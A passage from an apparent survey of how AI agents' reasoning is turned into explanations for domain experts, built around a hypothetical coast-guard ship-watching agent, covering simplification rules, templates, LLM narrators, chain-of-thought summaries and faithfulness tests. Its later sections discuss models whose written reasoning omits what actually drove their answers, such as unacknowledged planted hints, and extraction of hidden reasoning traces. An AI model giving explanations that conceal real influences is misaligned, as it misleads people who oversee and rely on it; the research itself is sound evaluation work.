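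Some of the texts in the study also omit premises that the system's rules require. A footnote in one fog forecast gives the rule that fog is likely in moist air and light winds after a clear night, but the filtered text never mentions clear skies. A cyclone forecast includes the rule that a wind speed of 130 km/h makes a cyclone Category 2, but omits that this cyclone is expected to reach that speed.

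The most serious case for an analyst is when the *Sea Witch* transfers its catch to another ship at sea. After all three rules are applied, the text still includes the transfer but omits four conditions that the system's definitions require: the ships were within 500 metres of each other, both had been stationary for over three hours, the other was a refrigerated cargo ship, and they were more than 40 km from shore. Blom and colleagues describe background knowledge as usually contextual and not about what a ship did, but staying still for three hours is something a ship does. An analyst who knew that the ships had met only briefly would find no mention of the three-hour stop in the shortest text, and so would have nothing to correct.

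On the *Corrin Bay* log, the three rules would improve on the fluent summary by keeping the agent's claim that the crew switched off the transponder, because that claim is inferred knowledge. But Flatten Rules would delete the rule behind the claim, and Filter Knowledge might treat the lack of a fault report as context and leave it out. The analyst would see what the agent inferred, but not how weak the evidence was.

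### Which version readers preferred

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded those who gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast or slowly, and analysed the other 111. The participants played an analyst who had to alert a team when the system reached an important conclusion. Eleven of the 18 scenarios were about ships and seven were about weather and other natural events. Each person saw six pairs of explanations, with a shorter and a fuller version side by side, and rated both from 1 to 7 on whether they understood the prediction and whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

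Participants usually rated the fuller version higher, and in five of the nine comparisons between rule combinations, they rated it significantly higher on all five questions. For example, texts with only Flatten Logic averaged 6.44 for understanding and 6.39 for completeness, while texts with all three rules averaged 5.34 and 4.90.

Removing the logical bookkeeping took away little that participants found helpful. When they compared the untouched proof with the Flatten Logic version, 65% found no additional helpful information in the longer text, and many called it repetitive. The paper's main text reports no significant difference on any question, but its appendix shows the untouched proof scoring higher for sufficient detail and completeness (p = 0.018 for each). The untouched proof also averaged lower for satisfaction and trustworthiness, though not significantly. The repetition may therefore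 have made the explanation look more thorough without adding useful information.

Deleting the inference rules was less popular. Where Blom and colleagues kept these rules, they put them in footnotes as short definitions, and participants said these helped them connect the facts. One participant complained that a fog forecast without them was "disjointed". Flatten Rules relies on readers to supply the missing step, but these readers preferred to see it. Horacek's earlier method for mathematical proofs, which Blom and colleagues drew on, can also split difficult inferences into smaller ones, while their simplification rules can only delete steps.

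Participants' opinions on background knowledge depended on the scenario. They saw no need for a heatwave forecast to point out that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25. But one participant found it useful that a forecast of thunderstorm-triggered asthma mentioned the high humidity. Blom and colleagues concluded that the type of information matters more than the amount.

They also gave the maritime scenarios to five people with a defence background, though not necessarily a maritime one. These experts, too, generally preferred the fuller versions, disliked the repetition and did not need the background facts. One was glad of the footnote defining illegal fishing activities, because it was not obvious that they "needn't involve any actual fish". Most used the footnotes to confirm what they already thought was obvious. This is useful, because an expert who compares the system's definition with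 her own may notice when they differ.

Blom and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few to establish what experts need. The participants also made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong, so the study measured their preferences but not their performance. Their preference for fuller texts is weak evidence that the extra steps were useful. In earlier experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, people preferred more detailed explanations even when the details were irrelevant to the cause. Blom's participants disliked the bookkeeping, so length alone did not determine the ratings, but a vivid and useless detail might still have raised them.

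### Translating the log upwards

Deleting steps leaves the rest in the system's own terms. Another approach combines low-level events into fewer events that mean more to the reader. It works most directly with *belief-desire-intention agents*, programs that store explicit beliefs about the world, goals to pursue and intentions to act. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a method by Harbers and colleagues in which an algorithm goes through such an agent's log on request and selects the beliefs and goals to mention.

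In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) summarise a framework they published in 2025. The framework describes the same behaviour at three levels: implementation for developers, design for the people who plan the agent's architecture, and domain for experts and end users. Each level has its own events and an *explanation function* that links an event to its cause at that level. *Mapping functions* build the events of a higher level from lower-level events.

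Suppose programmers had built the ship-watching agent this way. At the implementation level, the log might show that the agent received no position report, updated its belief store, created a goal, selected a plan, created an intention and triggered a database query. The mapping functions would turn this into a shorter design-level story in which the agent believed the ship had gone silent, adopted the goal of finding out why, formed the intention to check for radio faults, and ran the check. If a designer asked why the agent ran the check, the explanation function would return the nearest event that caused it, the new intention. If the designer then asked about the intention, the function would return the goal.

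An analyst would want the domain level, where the same events might become "The agent checked for a radio fault before flagging the ship." Yan and colleagues suggest deriving such events from use cases, which describe what a system should do for its users, but their prototype covers only the implementation and design levels, and they leave the domain level to future work. It may be the hardest of the three, because a small change of wording when translating events to this level can change the claim. For example, "The agent ruled out a radio fault" would overstate the result, because the agent only found no fault on file.

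A belief-desire-intention program uses the beliefs and goals in its explanation as data, whereas Montese estimates intentions from behaviour. For a self-driving car, the method records how often the car takes each action in each situation and where that action leads. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire, such as letting a pedestrian cross, is the probability that it will take the relevant action in a suitable situation. The system can then report that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

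Montese points out that this number reflects both what the car tends to choose and what its surroundings make likely. A car boxed in by traffic may score high for stopping without having chosen to stop. To separate the two, Montese is developing a second measure, the highest value the car could reach if it were free to choose every action. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that include language models.

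### Writing a separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson proposed a more radical solution in 1992. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add information from elsewhere, which makes explaining a separate problem to solve. Lacave and Díez describe how Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, did this. The expert system produced clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which to pass on. A separate module searched its own knowledge base on the subject for concepts that would justify those clues, and a final module put the result into English.

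Wick later described the task as "reconstructing plausible connections" between observed parts of the reasoning. He suggested that if a system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation could present one that is easier to understand. Engineers might then worry less about whether users could follow the system's own method. He also thought reconstruction could help find errors, because when the explanation module tries to justify a rule that the system learned from experience, it may find exceptions that the learning process missed.

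For the *Corrin Bay*, a REX-like program might receive two clues, the stop in closed waters and the gap in the signal. It could use its knowledge of fishing to explain that cargo ships sometimes meet fishing boats at sea to take on an illegal catch, and stop transmitting to hide the meeting. This argument is sensible, and the analyst could test it by checking whether radar showed a second ship. But the agent never considered a second ship, and the analyst would still not know that the agent had relied on the lack of a fault report.

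A year earlier, Moore and Paris (1991) had made the opposing case in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They held that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the software must build the text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They were objecting mainly to text that programmers write in advance, which can become wrong when the program changes. REX would also fall short of their requirement, because only the clues come from the system's reasoning.

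Moore and Paris also wanted to show users only part of the trace. One of their programs advises programmers on improving Lisp code, for example by replacing the command SETQ with SETF. It stores many differences between the two commands but mentions only that SETF can assign values to a wider range of variables, because this is the difference that makes code easier to maintain. It then defines "generalized variable", because its record of what the user knows does not include the term. So an explainer can select what serves the reader's purpose and add background the reader lacks, using only information already in the system.

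The better approach depends on what the expert is trying to judge. If the analyst only wants to know whether the *Corrin Bay* was fishing illegally, a good independent argument may be more useful to her than the agent's own. If she wants to know how much to rely on the flag, or whether the agent would still have raised it in bad weather, she needs the agent's actual reasoning, because a reconstruction could give her a confident but wrong answer about the weather.

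### True in every part, or covering the whole

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines two properties that these methods can reduce. *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system. Blom and colleagues' rules reduce completeness but mostly leave the remaining statements true. Wick and Thompson's approach can also reduce soundness.

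Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in explanations of a music recommender, which is not an agent in the full sense. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, heard up to eight recommended songs and studied explanations on paper. The soundest explanations described the real set of trees and showed a few of them. Less sound ones presented a single tree that imitated the set, or a tree that tested only one feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations included the system's confidence and more of the similar listeners, and the most complete added a diagram of the whole process.

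| Explanation | Understanding of the system | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Three of the four best scores | Most trusted |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest scores | Low perceived benefit for the effort |
| High soundness, low completeness | Among the worst | More trust than with the one-test tree, but low perceived benefit |
| Low soundness, high completeness | Second-highest average | Best perceived benefit for the effort, least trust |

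Completeness seemed to help most, although the researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Soundness alone had drawbacks. Participants shown the real trees pored over them, paid less attention to the overview, and expressed more than twice as much uncertainty as the others. The one-test tree was the simplest of the three, but participants given it experienced more mental demand and lost trust in the explanations. One participant could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation and energy never did.

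Each group had only four or five people, so these observations are tentative and need following up. The experiment also measured how well people understood the recommender in general, over sessions of up to two hours, and many of the added details described the whole system. It therefore provides little evidence about how many steps to include when an expert has minutes to judge one decision. The results do suggest that an overview of the process can be more useful than a precise account of one part. An explanation for the analyst might start with a sentence on how the agent decides that a silence is deliberate, and then give the details.

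Participants had trouble telling whether their explanation was incomplete or unsound. Those given sound but incomplete explanations and those given complete but unsound ones both rated them as slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

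Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness before completeness when users find a full explanation too much effort. That may be reasonable for music, where the harm from misunderstanding the system is a bad song. It is riskier for a domain expert, who may act on the details. If an explanation replaced the agent's real reason for suspecting the *Corrin Bay* with a simpler one, the analyst could check the simpler reason carefully, find it correct and send the boat without seeing the mistake in the real one.

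## Turning the chosen steps into prose

An explanation can include the right steps and still mislead through its wording. The summary of the *Corrin Bay* log ends with the claim that the pattern "points strongly to illegal fishing", but the log contains no measure of how strong the evidence is. The program that wrote the summary added "strongly". How a system writes its text affects how easily such additions occur and whether anyone can find them afterwards.

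### Filling in blanks

The simplest way to write the text is to fill in templates, as Mycin did, with one sentence pattern for each kind of event. An agent that monitors ships might use "Between [time] and [time], [ship] sent no position reports" for every gap in reporting it logs. A page of such sentences is tedious, but each word comes from either the record or the pattern, so anyone who finds a mistake can trace it to one or the other.

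The patterns themselves can be misleading. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, compare several explanations of one loan decision. The system behind it predicts credit risk and is not an agent. The applicant, a 22-year-old woman who rents her home, wants to borrow 3,632 euros over 24 months, and the system predicts that she is a good risk. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, gives each input a number for how far it moved the result. Here a positive number means a push towards "bad risk":

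| Input | SHAP value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | +0.13 | Against the applicant |
| Age | −0.12 | In her favour |
| Renting | −0.04 | In her favour |
| Loan duration | −0.03 | In her favour |
| Sex | −0.03 | In her favour |

TalkToModel, a template system, reports the good-risk prediction and adds that the credit amount "has a positive influence on the prediction". A loan officer would think the amount helped the applicant, but it was the only one of the five inputs that counted against her. The template gives the other four a "negative influence", which is just as misleading. The program copied every plus and minus sign correctly, but the template doesn't explain what a positive value means. Every good-risk explanation will have the same problem until someone corrects the template, which only needs to be done once.

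Templates also can't describe events their writers did not foresee. If the ship-watching agent started consulting weather forecasts and no template covered this, the step would be missing from the text. Because each sentence stands alone, readers also have to work out how the facts fit together, which is Cedro and Martens's main complaint about such lists.

### Letting a language model narrate

A language model can join the same facts into natural prose. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe a system that does this for SHAP explanations of single predictions, so it too explains something simpler than an agent. Its *narrator*, the language model GPT-4o, receives the name, value and SHAP contribution of the most influential inputs, a sentence on what the system predicts, and usually a few examples of the style the user wants. Its *grader*, also GPT-4o, then compares the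 text with the SHAP explanation. It scores three criteria, and a word count gives the fourth:

- **Accuracy:** whether the information in the text is correct (0 or 1). Omissions do not count against it.
- **Completeness:** whether the text mentions every input, with its value and the direction of its effect (0 to 2).
- **Fluency:** how closely the style matches the user's examples (0 to 4).
- **Conciseness:** how few words the text uses for each input (0 to 4).

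Zytek and colleagues illustrate differences in style with two versions of one house-price explanation:

| | "Precise" version | "Casual" version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the house | 1203 sq. ft. | "large" |
| Effect of the size | +$10,203 | about +$10,200 |
| Second floor | 0 sq. ft. | "lack of a second floor" |
| Effect of the second floor | −$4,782 | about −$4,700 |
| What the inputs affect | "the ML output" | "the price prediction" |

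The casual version is better in some ways. "Price prediction" is clearer than "ML output", and people don't normally talk about a second floor of zero square feet. The rounding is harmless, although $4,782 is closer to $4,800. The word "large" is the real problem, because this kind of SHAP explanation doesn't show how the house compares with others. It may also be wrong, since one of the paper's own sample narratives attributes a lower price to a living area of only 1,256 square feet. The casual version also leaves out the figure of 1,203 square feet, which a property valuer could have judged for herself.

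The grader also had trouble with such words. In a test on software that detects malicious PDF files, the style examples used comparisons such as "larger", and every narrative scored zero for accuracy under the paper's best settings. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the grader rejected the comparisons because it lacked information about typical file sizes, which they propose supplying. But the narrator lacked this information too, so its comparisons were guesses and the grader may have been right to reject them.

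Across nine sets of examples, matching the user's style reduced accuracy and completeness. The paper rescales each score to a maximum of 4:

| Style examples given to the narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three that the grader had approved | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

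An accuracy score of 3.11 means the grader accepted about 78% of the narratives. Zytek and colleagues think that the examples complicated the task and that some were inaccurate. The grader also made mistakes, such as rejecting a correct narrative about a mushroom's smell and gills, so the true loss may be smaller. The good result for the mixed set of examples is also doubtful, because the paper's accuracy figures by dataset for its two best settings average only 3.2.

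Adding the four scores, as the paper does, lets good style make up for a false statement. With equal weights, an inaccurate narrative with full marks on everything else would get 12 out of 16, more than the 11.3 averaged by the accurate, complete but wordy narratives written without examples. A user can give accuracy more weight, but the scale also lacks a separate grade for texts that are accurate but misleading. The group had earlier suggested one, and dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. The coast-guard summary, in which every factual statement is true, belongs in that category.

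The loan decision shows that a narrator can be much less accurate. Cedro and Martens gave GPT-4.1 the prediction, the applicant's details and the SHAP values, and had it write narratives using prompts from several systems. One narrative presents renting and the loan's duration as counting against the applicant, though both counted in her favor. It ends with the credit amount "tipping the prediction toward a higher risk classification", although the actual prediction was that she was a good risk. A programmer can fix the template's ambiguity by correcting one line, but these errors could differ from one applicant to the next.

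A narrative from another system, XAIstories, gets the prediction right but suggests that the large amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability", which is not in the SHAP explanation. It describes the applicant's age as a drawback, although age was the strongest factor in her favour. It also cites the small effect of sex as evidence that the model relied more on financial and situational details than on demographics. Age had almost as much influence as the amount, so the narrative could wrongly reassure a loan officer checking for age discrimination.

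The instructions can encourage such inventions. Cedro and Martens recommend telling the narrator to identify the "cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction, but SHAP values contain only the size and direction of each effect. A narrator that follows the instruction has to supply the mechanism from its general knowledge. Zytek and colleagues hope future systems will do this deliberately, for instance by explaining that older houses cost more because their materials are better. That might help a valuer understand the market, but unlike XPLAIN's justifications, it would not come from the knowledge used to build the system.

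A person who knows the system could instead decide the content and use the language model only for the wording. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software Explanations*, tested such a tool on replies to software users' questions. Six practitioners wrote explanations with and without it, and 17 other people were significantly more satisfied with the assisted versions. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the explanations were more accurate. Nobody has time to write an explanation by hand for every ship that an agent flags, but someone could use the method to prepare the agent's templates.

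### Imitating the reasons people give

Another way to get natural wording is to learn it from people doing the same task. In 2019, Communications of the ACM described an agent that plays *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog must dodge traffic as it crosses the screen. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology and two other universities asked people to play the game and explain every move, then trained a neural network to produce similar explanations from the state of the game and the agent's action. Upol Ehsan, the lead author, compared this to machine translation from French into English, with the agent's internal state as the source language.

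The comparison is generous, because the players were explaining their own moves, not the agent's. The network is the kind of text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. If the agent jumped left because of a quirk of its training, the network could still write that the frog was avoiding a car. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist outside the team, said that the rationales "do not attempt to explain the agent's underlying decision making process" but justify its actions in terms that people understand. Readers preferred rationales that took the whole board into account to ones limited to the frog's surroundings. They liked descriptions written by people even more, though they weren't told which ones those were.

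This method could be especially misleading for experts. Suppose the coast guard recorded its analysts' reasons for suspecting ships and trained a network on them. Analysts often attribute a long silence to concealment, so the network would learn to give that explanation even when the agent had flagged the ship for something else. Because the explanation would sound like a colleague's, the analyst would be less likely to question it.

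### Summarising a chain of thought

Language-model agents already write out much of their reasoning, but the companies that sell the most capable ones do not usually show that text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current developer guide, users never see the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and with most recent Claude models, even the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. Some of these models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer if asked. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also provides a summary on request but not the original, while Google's *Thinking* calls its summaries "abbreviated output". Models that anyone can download are more open. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* includes instructions for returning the full text.

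Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the "key ideas", but which ideas are key depends on the reader. Without information about the poor reception along the analyst's coast, a summarising model has little basis for keeping a remark that no fault was on file. The style of a summary can also hide where its content came from. Google's sample summary for a simple quadratic equation includes "My gut tells me to try factoring", and the reader can't tell whether the original chain of thought contained anything like that or the summary added it.

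On programming problems, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary shown to users. Length alone is weak evidence that a summary leaves out anything important, because a chain of thought can contain repetition and dead ends. But one summary covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer and none of the mathematics. The researchers had searched for bad cases, so this example does not show how common they are.

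The other study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), used OpenAI models to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt, even though the models had produced thousands of tokens of reasoning. The researchers did not evaluate the summaries because they saw nothing reliable to score. Neither study measured how often a summary leaves out a step that would have changed an expert's mind. Even a perfect summary would have the faults of the reasoning it summarizes, which *State over Tokens* (2025) argues is not a faithful explanation of the model's computation.

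### Scoring readability

Researchers often measure readability with a formula, because it is cheap and gives the same result every time. The most common one is Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2024) treats scores above 80 as suitable for sixth graders, 60 to 80 for middle school, 40 to 60 for high school and below 40 for college.

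The inference about the *Corrin Bay*'s transponder could take either of these forms:

> **A.** The agent found no reception fault on file, so it inferred deliberate transponder deactivation.

> **B.** The agent looked for a fault that could have cut off the ship's signal and found none on file. So it took the gap to mean that the crew had turned off the device that sends out the ship's position.

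| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | 27 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 14 − 84.6 × 1.929 | 29.5 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 45 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 13.33 − 84.6 × 1.125 | 98.1 |

By this measure, reading A takes a college education, while an eleven-year-old could read B. That might well be right for a member of the public, but the analyst sees the word "transponder" every night, and she can get the inference from A in about a third of the words. The formula uses syllables as a stand-in for difficulty, which works badly for readers whose everyday vocabulary includes long technical terms.

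Version B also loses the distinction between a reception fault, for example at the coast station, and a failure of the ship's own equipment, which the agent never checked. "A fault that could have cut off the ship's signal" could mean either, so an analyst could think that the agent had considered more innocent explanations than it had.

The formula doesn't measure meaning either. Changing the agent's finding in A from "no reception fault" to "a reception fault" would make the inference nonsensical, but the score would still be 29.5. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score either. A designer who selects explanations by their Flesch score will therefore tend to replace technical terms with everyday words, even when readers don't need the change or it alters the meaning.

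### Asking for a reading level

A designer can also ask a language model to write for a particular audience. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov asked four small open models to classify texts and explain each answer in three sentences to a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade student. The tasks, none of which involved an agent, were checking medical claims, detecting hate speech and judging how two statements relate.

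Hsu and colleagues found that explanations became simpler when the prompt specified a younger reader, but they differed less than requested and tended towards a medium reading level. The models' accuracy changed little. One model checked medical claims correctly 52.8% of the time when writing for college students and 50.2% when writing for sixth-graders. The instruction mostly changed the explanation rather than the answer, as one would expect if the explanation is ordinary generated text that adapts to its prompt. The researchers did not test whether any version reflected how the model had decided.

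A language model used as an automatic scorer flagged more mistakes in the simpler explanations, though usually minor ones. It may be biased towards longer or more elaborate text. Five people with backgrounds in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 of the hate-speech explanations and tried to identify the intended level. They were right 23.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They rated coherence at about 3 out of 4 for every level.

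These readers also barely agreed with one another, so the study provides little evidence about what suits a given person, and none about specialists in the subject. Today's larger models may follow such instructions more closely, but a school grade is still a poor description of a domain expert. The analyst may want college-level vocabulary for radio equipment and a very plain account of how the agent weighs evidence, and a single reading level can't specify both.

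### Measuring how much a text reads like a story

Cedro and Martens want to measure whether an explanation is a connected account or a list, which readability formulas don't measure. They propose seven measures of *narrativity*, covering continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and varied vocabulary. All seven start from *perplexity*, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Perplexity alone is misleading because repetitive templates are very predictable and so score well.

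To test for continuous structure, they shuffle the sentences and calculate how much the perplexity rises:

(shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) ÷ original perplexity

In an example based on the same loan application, shuffling raised the perplexity of a narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, which gives a score of 0.52. A list of the same facts went from 4.65 to 6.49 and scored 0.40. The order of the sentences mattered more in the narrative. The fluency measure rewards variety as well as predictability:

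(share of two-word sequences that are distinct)² ÷ ln(perplexity)

The narrative scored 0.31 on this measure and the list scored 0.25. The other five measures track how quickly the text becomes predictable as sentences are added, and adjust for features such as connecting words, verbs, or causal phrases like "as a result".

Across six datasets, the new measures separated narratives from templates more consistently than the older ones did. To show how easily an empty text can score well on the older measures, Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph of tautologies, including "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". It matched or beat the real narrative on most of the older measures. But their figures also give the paragraph a score of 0.94² ÷ ln(17.37), or 0.31, on fluency, one of the new measures. The real narrative received the same score, so fluency did not distinguish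 it from the tautologies.

None of the seven metrics compares the text with the SHAP values. On the credit data, the prompt that produced the narrative with the wrong prediction had the highest average for continuous structure. Cedro and Martens leave the question of whether higher scores go with better understanding or more accurate decisions to future studies. Until then, a bank that chose its explanation system by narrativity could get well-written explanations for refusing applicants its model had approved.

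## Checking that the text matches the reasoning

Readability and narrativity scores depend only on the text, but checking faithfulness requires comparing the text with something outside it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so every test uses a substitute and makes its own assumptions. Two tests can therefore disagree about the same explanation. Most tests also use single exam-style questions rather than agents that work through many steps.

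### Comparing the text with known numbers

The most direct way to check an explanation is to compare it with the record the writer worked from, if the checker can see that record. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, checked explanations this way for agents that had learned by trial and error, in simulation, to balance a pole on a moving cart or land a spacecraft. For each action, they used a technique called Integrated Gradients to score how much each feature of the situation, such as the pole's angle, influenced the agent's choice. A language model then wrote an explanation from these scores, the situation, the action and a description of the task.

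People then scored the explanations for *soundness*, which here means logical consistency, and *fidelity*, which means agreement with the influence numbers. (Kulesza and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the truth of each part, which is closer to fidelity here.) Suppose the pole's angle has by far the largest influence number. An explanation that credits the cart's speed would fail on fidelity. One that names the angle but says the agent pushed the cart to tip the pole over would fail on soundness, because the agent's goal is to keep the pole upright.

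With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the language models often made reasoning errors. Larger models did better when a search procedure had them repeatedly criticise and rewrite each explanation, which raised soundness by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average. Smaller models gained more from extra training, which raised soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%. The search chose among drafts using a language model's scores for soundness and fidelity, plus a bonus for fluency, so it optimised for much the same qualities that the researchers later measured. A language model used as a judge ranked the explanations much as people did (a correlation of 0.88).

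A high fidelity score shows only that the writer reported the influence numbers correctly. Those numbers may not reflect how the network chose its action, and they include no intermediate steps to check an explanation against.

A chain of thought comes with no such numbers, but a reader can at least look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that miscalculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16. The model then uses the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning a correction, so the 13 did not come from the written calculation.

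A text without contradictions proves much less. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used software to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in the reasoning of seven models on four benchmarks. The coherence scores had no significant correlation with accuracy or with any of the four other qualities they measured. They did not measure faithfulness, and with only 28 combinations of model and benchmark, they could have missed a weak correlation.

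### Altering a step

Researchers can also edit a chain of thought, let the model continue from the edited version and see whether its answer changes. For example, they could change line 4 of the ship-watching agent's reasoning to read that a reception fault *was* on file. If the agent still concluded that the *Corrin Bay* was fishing illegally, its conclusion would not have depended on that line, however reasonable the line looked.

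Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount one example in which Lanham's team deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Lanham and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much they relied on their written reasoning, and that larger models seemed less faithful. But a low faithfulness score may partly reflect ability, because a model that can answer a question without writing anything will keep its answer even if the text is changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this objection in its title.

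If the answer stays the same after a step is edited, the model could do without that step. The step may still have played a part in the original run, because a model can reach the same result by several internal routes at once, and when an edit blocks one route, another can take over. When the answer does change, we know that the text affects what the model does next. But the edit may have produced text that the model would never have written, which can make its behaviour unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the step. Even if the step did affect the answer, something the model didn't write down may have influenced it too.

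*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that deleting a step tests whether the model needs the text, while inserting an error tests whether the text constrains what follows. A model might need none of its written steps and still go wrong if someone inserts an incorrect one.

Researchers can also edit the evidence instead of the reasoning. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026), a model reads a description of where some objects are, answers a question and lists the sentences it relied on. Those sentences are *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer from them alone, and *necessary* if it answers "don't know" without them. This test suits an agent that cites its sources. If the ship-watching agent cited the fault register, its developers could remove the register and check whether the agent still inferred concealment.

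### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without editing the text. They cut off a chain of thought just before the step and have the model complete it 50 times, counting how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same with the step included. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

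A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches the original answer from s with no constraint on how it continues, and Q(s, a) is that chance after it has written a.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checks its work twice in similar words. The first check, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", has no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, it rechecks "the coordinate assignment for point A" and finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Little in the wording would lead a reader to pick the second check over the first.

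Fifty runs are too few to detect a small change at a single step, so Du and colleagues looked for places where the chance shifted and stayed shifted, and pooled the runs on either side. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the chance by more than 0.1. In the main test, on mathematics solutions by the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps qualified.

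The researchers then had four language models rate the importance of every step from the text alone, and scored each model on how well its ratings ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ratings would score about 0.02, and a perfect model would score only about 0.6 because the measured labels are uncertain. The best model scored 0.065 on problems from the main benchmarks and 0.080 on problems from a separate competition.

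Training the same four models on measured examples helped, but much more for solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

| Trained judges, main benchmarks | Incorrect solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Best attainable score | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of their top 0.5% of picks that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Best attainable share | About 61% | 72% |

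Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, when the model went wrong, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, as if the model had made up the answer at the last moment, so a judge can do well on such cases by picking the end of the solution. Second, an obvious mistake may be easier to notice than the step that made a correct solution possible. In correct solutions, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the steps most often consequential, and as in the geometry example, a useful one can look much like a useless one. Larger trained judges did hardly better than small ones, which may mean that the text contains little information about which steps mattered.

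This is a problem for any system that selects the "key ideas" of a chain of thought by reading it. However, the evidence comes mainly from small models doing mathematics, and the judges were language models. A mathematician might do better, although the experiment gives no indication of how.

Advantage also measures only one kind of importance. If a model would make a calculation in almost any continuation, writing it down barely changes the odds of success, so the calculation's advantage is close to zero. This is true even if the solution is invalid without it. An expert who wants to check the argument needs to see that calculation. Advantage is more useful to someone who wants to know where the run could have turned out differently.

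### Planting a hint

In another test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and count how many of its explanations acknowledge the hint. As precautions, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended because a model choosing among a few options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

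Suppose the coast guard reruns its agent on 400 old cases in which it had raised no alarm, and adds a note that the duty officer suspects illegal fishing. In 100 cases the agent now flags the ship, and 30 of those explanations mention the note. The acknowledgement rate is

30 ÷ 100 = 30%

The other 300 cases don't count, because nothing shows that the note affected them. Some of the 100 changes may have happened by chance. If ten of them would have happened without the note, and none of those ten explanations mentioned it, the rate for the remaining cases would be 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. The coast guard could estimate how many changes were due to chance by running the cases again without the note.

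The 30% applies only to notes of this kind. It doesn't measure how often the explanations would mention the ship's flag, a weather report or a habit left over from training, because nobody planted those. It also doesn't mean that 30% of the explanations are faithful, since the 30 that mention the note could have left out something else. The other 70 left out something that almost certainly mattered, though the reasons they do give may also have played a part.

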